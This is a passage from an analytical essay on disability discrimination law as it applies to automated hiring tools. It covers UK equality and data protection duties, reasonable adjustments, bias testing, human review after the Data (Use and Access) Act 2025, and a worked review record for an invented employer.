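An impact ratio would be the same in both rows because the model's outputs do not change. Conditional estimation parity fails in the first row and holds in the second. It therefore captures a difference judges care about, between a tool that reproduces managers' prejudices and one that detects a real difference relevant to the job.

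Nobody observes the true figures. In the Finnish credit case, the bank's model ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even after accounting for legitimate characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson could treat the gap as error because the tribunal had decided that the two groups' creditworthiness should not legitimately differ, so the formula needed the tribunal's judgement as an input. They acknowledge this, writing that courts can act as an "oracle", and they propose no numerical threshold for legality.

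Their framework still helps developers find out which choices will need defending. It covers less of the law than its title suggests, because it lists only direct and indirect discrimination as prohibited conduct and leaves out section 15 and the duty to make adjustments. Part of this gap could be filled. Binns and Kirkham describe lenders whose models link correct capitalisation to a higher chance of repayment. That link may not exist for someone with dyslexia, and the framework could treat their lower score as an estimation error. It could not treat Meadow's silence the same way, because the silence was not an error in any estimate.

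Safeguards that rely on calculation may need justifying too. A developer can program a tool to withhold a prediction when the model is too uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that biased or uneven training data can make a model less certain about some groups, so the uncertainty threshold may be indirectly discriminatory.

### Putting a price on an adjustment

One could also model the weighing of costs and benefits by saying that an employer owes an adjustment if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the adjustment will work, *B* is the value of removing the disadvantage and *C* is the cost. This is close to Judge Posner's reading of the ADA, and it makes disagreements easier to locate. If two people agree on *p* and *C* but reach different answers, they disagree about *B*, the value of letting someone compete for a job.

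The cost is the easiest part to calculate. Specialist software at £900 is 0.001% of annual turnover for a company that takes £90 million a year, and 1% for a shop that takes £90,000. Neither country's law sets a percentage that counts as too much.

British law also departs from the formula. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of making a test usable, and a court values a usable test at £5,000. The expected benefit is £500, less than the £900 cost, so the formula would not require the company to buy it. But according to Binns and Kirkham, an adjustment can be reasonable in Britain even if there is "just a prospect" that it will succeed. A tribunal could therefore expect the larger company to buy the software.

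A developer might try to build the adjustment into the tool. Binns and Kirkham discuss software that scores video interviews and marks down people with speech impairments, and suggest that an employer might reweight or discount those scores. The Equality Act allows this more favourable treatment. Suppose that applicants who stammer lose ten points on average, and the tool closes the average gap by adding ten points for anyone who declares a stammer. An applicant who would have lost only two points ends up eight ahead, while one who would have lost 25 is still 15 short and may be owed something else, such as written questions. The correction passes a group test but leaves the individual duty unmet for the person who needs it most. It also helps only people who are willing to disclose a disability to the system.

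### What a calculation can supply

More of the proportionality test can be computed than of the duty to make adjustments, because a tool used on thousands of people produces far more data than a single request for an adjustment. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems under EU law, concludes that a fairness metric is valuable for identifying risk but cannot by itself assess aims, justification or proportionality. Each step of the two duties can be divided in the same way, into what can be computed and what cannot.

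| Question | What a calculation can supply | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Justifying a disadvantage** | | |
| Is there a disadvantage? | Selection rates, the size of the gap, the odds that it arose by chance | Whom to compare, what to hold constant, how large a gap matters |
| Is the aim legitimate? | Nothing | Whether the employer really needs what the tool predicts |
| Does the tool serve the aim? | Its accuracy for people whose outcomes are known | Whether those outcomes are the right ones, and whether the accuracy will last |
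| Would something less harmful do? | The results of other models and cut-offs | Which methods to try, and how much loss of performance to accept |
| Does the benefit outweigh the harm? | How many people gain or lose | How much each gain or loss matters |
| **Adjusting for one person** | | |
| Did the employer know? | The dates of requests and replies, if it kept them | Whether it should have asked more |
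| Is this person at a disadvantage? | Some faults in the test, such as images without descriptions | How the test works for her |
| Would the change help? | Usually very little until she tries it | Whether a small chance of success is enough |
| Should the employer have made it? | The cost, the staff time and the share of its budget | Whether that was too much to expect of this employer |

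## Reviewing a classifier so that both duties can be met

An employer can make every judgement the two duties require and still lose a claim for lack of evidence, because it bears much of the burden of proof. A single review can collect most of the evidence it needs. Suppose the invented employer with 1,000 applicants is hiring people to answer customers' written complaints, and starts its review only after all five screen-reader users have failed the test. It puts the recruitment manager in charge and gives her authority to stop the test.

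### The aim and the skill

The manager first writes down why the company tests applicants and which skill the test should measure. She could choose a broad aim, such as finding good staff, or a narrow one, such as finding people who can read a complaint and pick a suitable remedy. Nobody will dispute the broad aim, but it is hard to prove that a particular test serves it. The narrow aim gives the company a claim it can check, for example by comparing test scores with the quality of new employees' replies. It also exposes requirements that nobody chose deliberately, such as a timer or a question with pictures for answers, because the aim does not explain why the test has them.

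A private employer in Britain may rely on an aim it did not have in mind when it adopted a rule. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a case about a law firm's retirement rule. But a tribunal may be sceptical of an aim that the employer first raises in its defence. Public authorities have less freedom, because they must consider equality before they decide.

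### The interface

The manager then has someone take the test as a disabled applicant would. This step comes before any statistical analysis because it needs no applicants and takes an afternoon. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists an inaccessible interface among the causes of discriminatory AI.

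She can scan the pages for faults with a program, ask a colleague to try them with a free screen reader, or pay people who use one every day to test them. The scan takes minutes and finds images without descriptions, but it does not show whether a description such as "chart 2" is useful. The colleague will notice the timer running during the instructions, but as a beginner he may not know whether a difficulty comes from the test or from his inexperience. Experienced users give the best evidence and cost the most. A sensible compromise is to scan every new version and pay experienced users to test the first version before it goes live and again after any major change.

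The check should include the pages around the questions, such as the account creation page, where Mr Mallon's difficulty with AECOM began. An online test may also use software that identifies people by how they type to confirm who is answering, but Binns and Kirkham point out that such software may not work for someone with missing fingers.

An accessible page does not remove every barrier. Ms Brookes could read every question in the Government Legal Service's test, but she had difficulty with the multiple-choice format.

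### Collecting disability data in the UK

To compare pass rates, the manager needs to know who is disabled. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), information about disability is health data, a "special category" that an organisation may use only if it meets an extra legal condition. No condition is specifically about testing AI for discrimination, but the ICO accepts that an employer can rely on the condition for monitoring equality of opportunity in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. In the ICO's example, an employer asks a sample of applicants about their religion to find out whether its CV-scoring tool underrates some of them.

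The condition does not cover using the data to make decisions about a particular person. The separate question about what an applicant needs for the test must therefore rely on the condition for duties under employment law.

The manager can ask everyone an optional monitoring question, or collect no labels and rely on the interface check and volunteers. Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) argues for caution because small groups and reluctance to disclose will always leave gaps in the data, and people with rare conditions are easier to identify. If more data cannot remove the bias, it is harder to argue that collecting the data is necessary.

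That argument is strong against collecting large amounts of health data to train a model, but weaker against an optional question whose answers the company uses only to look for barriers, since even a few answers can show where to look. Applicants could still be identified, however. If a report shows that none of four screen-reader users passed, a colleague who knows that a blind applicant was one of them also knows her result. The company should keep such figures inside the review team and publish a range, such as "fewer than ten".

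American employers generally cannot ask before making an offer, so they depend more on volunteers and on checking the test itself.

### Pass rates and their uncertainty

The company's own figures differ slightly from the true ones because it knows of only four of the five screen-reader users. The fifth disclosed nothing, so the company counts that person among everyone else. The ranges in the table show roughly which underlying pass rates are compatible with each result. They are calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula that is suitable for small groups.

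| Group, as the company sees it | Passed | Pass rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 190 of 951 | 20% | 18% to 23% |
| Disabled applicants | 9 of 49 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| Known screen-reader users | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% |

The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 0.92, but a similar calculation gives a range of 0.50 to 1.68, so the data are compatible with disabled people doing anywhere from half as well as others on the test to much better.

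The manager also has to decide which results should lead her to investigate. In a small group, a ratio below 0.8 will often occur by chance. A significance test produces fewer false alarms, but with four known screen-reader users in each round, it could not detect a complete barrier until the fourth round. Since a false alarm takes an afternoon to check, the ratio is the better trigger for small groups. She adds a rule that the company will inspect the test whenever every known user of a particular kind of equipment fails. If an applicant has reported a problem, she continues her inquiry even when the ratio is above 0.8.

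These rates cover only people who applied. The EHRC has approached LinkedIn about the tools that let employers choose who sees a job advertisement, according to the ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the regulator's AI compliance lead. Targeting by current employer, education or group membership may indirectly select by sex. An employer that advertises this way could have equal pass rates for the men and women who applied, even though few women saw the advertisement.

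### Alternatives and reasons

For each alternative, the manager records what it would cost, how well it would identify suitable people, who it would help, and why the company accepted or rejected it. A reason such as "not practical" is too vague for a tribunal to assess. In *Brookes*, the tribunal found that the employer had refused on principle to accept written answers. A dated note of what they would have cost might have helped the employer.

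The company considers asking all applicants to write a reply to a sample complaint. This would measure the skill more directly, but marking 1,000 replies at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, so the company decides to use the exercise only for applicants who cannot use the online test. It also considers a lower cut-off, which would pass more people but do little for someone whose software cannot read the answers.

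The company needs to compare only a few obvious alternatives if one of them easily removes the problem, as repairing the question does here. A large employer whose test leaves a lasting gap between groups has more reason to try many other cut-offs and models, because each applicant it wrongly excludes adds to the harm it must justify.

Some of the evidence has to come from the supplier. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* suggests asking which demographic groups the developer trained the model on, what bias it found and what fairness tests it ran. The manager should also ask which assistive technologies the supplier tested the product with, and which version it tested.

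### Human review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Until February 2026, UK data protection law largely prohibited organisations from making important decisions about people by software alone. The main exceptions were explicit consent, necessity for a contract and authorisation by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that regime with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which permit such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

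The safeguards apply when a significant decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, is made without meaningful human involvement. To be meaningful, according to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the involvement must come from a person who considers the relevant information before the decision takes effect, understands the system and has authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because a person must do this for every applicant.

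Many employers do not meet that standard. More than 30 employers volunteered evidence for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably rejecting people by software alone. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager read the answers of candidates the tool had marked green and glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO did not audit the employers who gave evidence, and they are not a representative sample, but employers with something to hide were unlikely to volunteer.

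An employer therefore has to choose between having a person consider every applicant and automating the decision with safeguards. For the invented company, reading 1,000 applications at six minutes each would take 100 hours. If it automates instead, it must tell each rejected applicant how the software reached the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person review it if she asks. If one in 20 of the 801 rejected applicants asked and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 20 hours. Having a person read every application catches mistakes that nobody reports. That matters for disabled people, some of whom may find it harder to challenge a decision, as the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns.

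Neither choice is enough to meet the duty to make adjustments. A reviewer who rereads a blind applicant's test will see that she left question 6 unanswered, but not whether she could have answered it. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer must also consider any evidence the applicant adds. He needs authority to assess her in another way. The guidance allows a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex. The company may have filled the job by then, so it should set its own deadline in days.

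Some automatic rejections fall outside these safeguards. Under the ICO's *Key findings*, when software rejects an applicant over a yes-or-no question about a fixed requirement, such as a qualification, the rejection is not a "decision" because a person has already made the rule. Equality law still applies to such rules. The degree requirement that disadvantaged Mr Homer was one, and a question about holding a driving licence could exclude people with epilepsy from a job that involves little driving.

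### Another route before, during and after the test

Before the test, the company should tell applicants what it involves, including any timer, pictures, speech or video, and ask whether they need anything changed. Every page of the test should have a way to pause, along with a phone number and email address that staff answer. When the company rejects applicants, it should offer to reassess any who had a problem taking the test, because some people discover a barrier only once they have started.

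The company could offer one standard alternative or let staff arrange what each person needs. A standard alternative is quick and easy to explain, and the ICO found that employers often offered a telephone interview. But many deaf applicants couldn't use a telephone interview, and for someone who stammers it could be worse than the original test. It would probably be best to offer a standard alternative and let staff arrange something else when it doesn't suit the applicant.

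The person who handles accommodation requests needs the power to waive the test, extend a deadline and put someone through to interview. A hiring manager knows the job best, but a central team can answer faster and keep medical details away from whoever makes the hiring decision. In the United States, the ADA requires employers to keep such details confidential and store them separately from the personnel file.

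Automating the adjustments too can create legal difficulties. Researchers whom Binns and Kirkham cite propose sending people who stammer to a speech-recognition model built for them. In the UK, Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use health data, and the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) extends this to health information that the system deliberately infers, rightly or wrongly. The company would normally need either the applicant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The ICO doubts that consent is a suitable basis for most recruitment, because applicants are rarely free to refuse. The company can avoid most of these difficulties by having a member of staff ask the applicant what she needs and then decide.

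### Requests, delays and outcomes

The log should record the date of each request, the barrier, the date of the first reply, what the company offered, whether it worked and how long it took. The manager needs to know the barrier ("software skips question 6") but seldom the diagnosis. She should also log requests the company refused and people who withdrew while waiting.

A second log records each result that a reviewer changed and why. In an ICO case study, an employer that scored chat-based assessments did not track how often staff offered jobs to people the tool had marked red, so it could not tell how much staff relied on the tool. Dated notes of managers disagreeing with the scores would also help an employer that has to prove that people made the decisions. Meta, for example, disputes the claim that AI chose whom it laid off and maintains that people did, according to the Institute for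 Employment Studies' *AI and inclusion* (2026).

A British employer can record all this in its data protection impact assessment, which the UK GDPR requires before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Many of the assessments the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) saw left out things the law requires.

### When to reopen the review

A yearly review is easy to schedule, but a supplier can change its model the day after the review. Reviewing after every change is safer but costs more. The company can combine the two by doing a short check whenever the supplier updates the test and a full review every year. It should also reopen the review if the job or cut-off changes, a trigger is met, an applicant reports a new barrier or a cheaper adjustment becomes available. Its contract must require the supplier to give notice of updates.

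### The public sector equality duty

Under section 149 of the Equality Act, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty also binds private bodies when they carry out public functions, but not an ordinary company hiring its own staff. The duty requires proper consideration of these matters but does not guarantee a particular result.

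In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software that matched faces in public places with a police watchlist. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found no clear evidence that the software was biased, but held that the police had breached the duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out, and that they could not delegate the duty to the supplier. A council that buys a hiring tool should therefore obtain test results it can examine, or arrange its own tests, before it uses the tool.

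The EHRC's *Public sector equality duty and data protection* helps authorities to collect equality data lawfully for this purpose. The EHRC's employment code still dates from 2011, and the ICO's guidance is unsettled, although Articles 22A to 22D are in force. The ICO opened a consultation on its updated guidance in March (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn.

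### California and the European Union

California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment discrimination regulations, effective 1 October 2025. The amendments cover software that makes or helps people make employment decisions, and they apply to most employers with five or more employees. Employers must keep the data from such software for four years. Under the rules, tests of reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against some disabled people, so an employer may have to offer an accommodation. A game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical inquiry.

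The Californian rules also make bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and extensive the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about the results. Passing a bias test is not a complete defence, and not testing does not automatically make an employer liable. An employer that found and repaired a barrier has better evidence than one that only passed a test.

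The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which creates duties to examine training data for bias and provide for human oversight. Under amendments described in Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments, in force since July 2026, also widen the legal basis for using sensitive data in certain bias checks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act will not govern a British company's use of its own software to hire only in Britain, but suppliers that sell in both Britain and the EU will have to comply with it.

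The older EU limits on purely automated decisions already apply. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### The Workday ruling on bias tests

An employer can benefit legally from keeping its bias tests secret. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data to the applicants suing it. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications for legal advice confidential. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not given the data to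 a regulator.

Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The applicants argued that the company could not advertise the tests and then withhold them. The judge held that mentioning them outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

The applicants also wanted data about the people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. The judge refused this too, because Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Some customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday, so she encouraged the two sides to find a solution. But she ordered Workday to produce its workforce reports and federal contractor documents, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

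Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing. This is sound advice for keeping test results out of a lawsuit, but it makes the tests less useful. Workday's argument depended on the tests not serving a business purpose, so a company that gives the results to its engineers to improve the product may weaken its claim to privilege. American courts also generally do not let a party rely on part of its privileged evidence and withhold the rest, so a California employer that wants credit for its testing may have to disclose it.

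The hypothetical company can keep its review record as an ordinary business document and ask its lawyers for separate, confidential advice on its legal risk. The record may then help a claimant, but a British employer has to prove justification and can hardly rely on tests it refuses to disclose.

### Signs that a review is failing

If no applicant has asked for an adjustment, the most likely reason is that people cannot find out how to ask or are afraid to. Suppose 50 applicants are disabled and each has a one-in-ten chance of needing an adjustment. The chance that none needs one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The manager can look for the cause by trying to request an adjustment herself, using only the information applicants can see.

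Reviewers who never change a result may have an excellent tool, or may simply be accepting its answers. One way to check is to give them 50 old applications with the scores hidden. If they would have passed eight people whom the tool rejected, they have been deferring to it. Frequent changes are also a warning, because they suggest that the tool is often wrong.

A report with only one figure for disability is a sign that nobody has looked for particular barriers. The manager should list the results of the interface check beside that figure, by type of equipment.

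A supplier's "bias-free" label does not replace test results. The EEOC has explained that such claims usually concern race and sex. If the company has the label on file but no figures, dates or list of the groups tested, it does not know what the supplier checked.

Keeping test results secret inside a company is as bad as keeping them secret in court. A file may record that testing took place even though the person who could fix the test has never seen the results. The simplest check is to ask that person what the last results were.

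### The invented company's review record

The company's first review found the faults in question 6 and the timer. It also found that nobody had replied to the applicant who asked for an accessible version two weeks before the test. Recording this gives her evidence of a breach, but she already has her own copy of the email, and the record also shows how the company responded to the finding.

The company could not identify every screen-reader user, so it wrote to all 801 people it had rejected and offered a new attempt to anyone whose equipment had not worked with the test. All names, dates and figures in this record are invented.

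| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and job | Online test, version 3.1, for complaints advisers. It decides who is interviewed. |
| Person responsible | Recruitment manager. She can stop the test or waive it for anyone. |
| Aim and skill | To find people who can read a complaint and choose a suitable remedy. The job does not require answers within minutes. |
| Evidence that the test works | Among 60 recent recruits, higher scorers wrote better replies, marked without names. No evidence yet about people below the cut-off. |
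| Interface | 2 March: two experienced screen-reader users found pictures without descriptions in question 6 and a timer that ran during the spoken instructions. Repaired on 4 March. The same testers completed it on 5 March. |
| First results | Disabled 9 of 49 (18%, range 10% to 31%); everyone else 190 of 951 (20%). Ratio 0.92. Known screen-reader users 0 of 4, which triggered an inspection. |
| Alternatives | Written exercise for all: rejected, 167 hours of marking, but available on request. Lower cut-off: rejected, does not remove the barrier. Recruiters reading every CV: not yet compared, trial planned for the next round. |
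| Requests | One before the test, with no reply because nobody was monitoring the inbox. One applicant stated on his form that he was blind, and nobody asked what he needed. One wrote after failing. |
| Remedy | Apologies sent to all three. New attempt offered to all 801 rejected applicants on 6 March, before interviews. Five accepted, including one who had not previously disclosed a disability. One passed. |
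| Results after the new attempts | Disabled 10 of 50 (20%); everyone else 190 of 950 (20%). Ratio 1.0. |
| Human review | Software alone rejected the 801. Rejection emails now explain the result and how to contest it. A named recruiter replies within two working days and can reassess or pass anyone. |
| Still unresolved | No check yet with voice control or for applicants with dyslexia. Both due by 30 April. |
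| Next review | When the supplier updates the test, the job or cut-off changes, or someone reports a new barrier, and by 2 March next year at the latest. |
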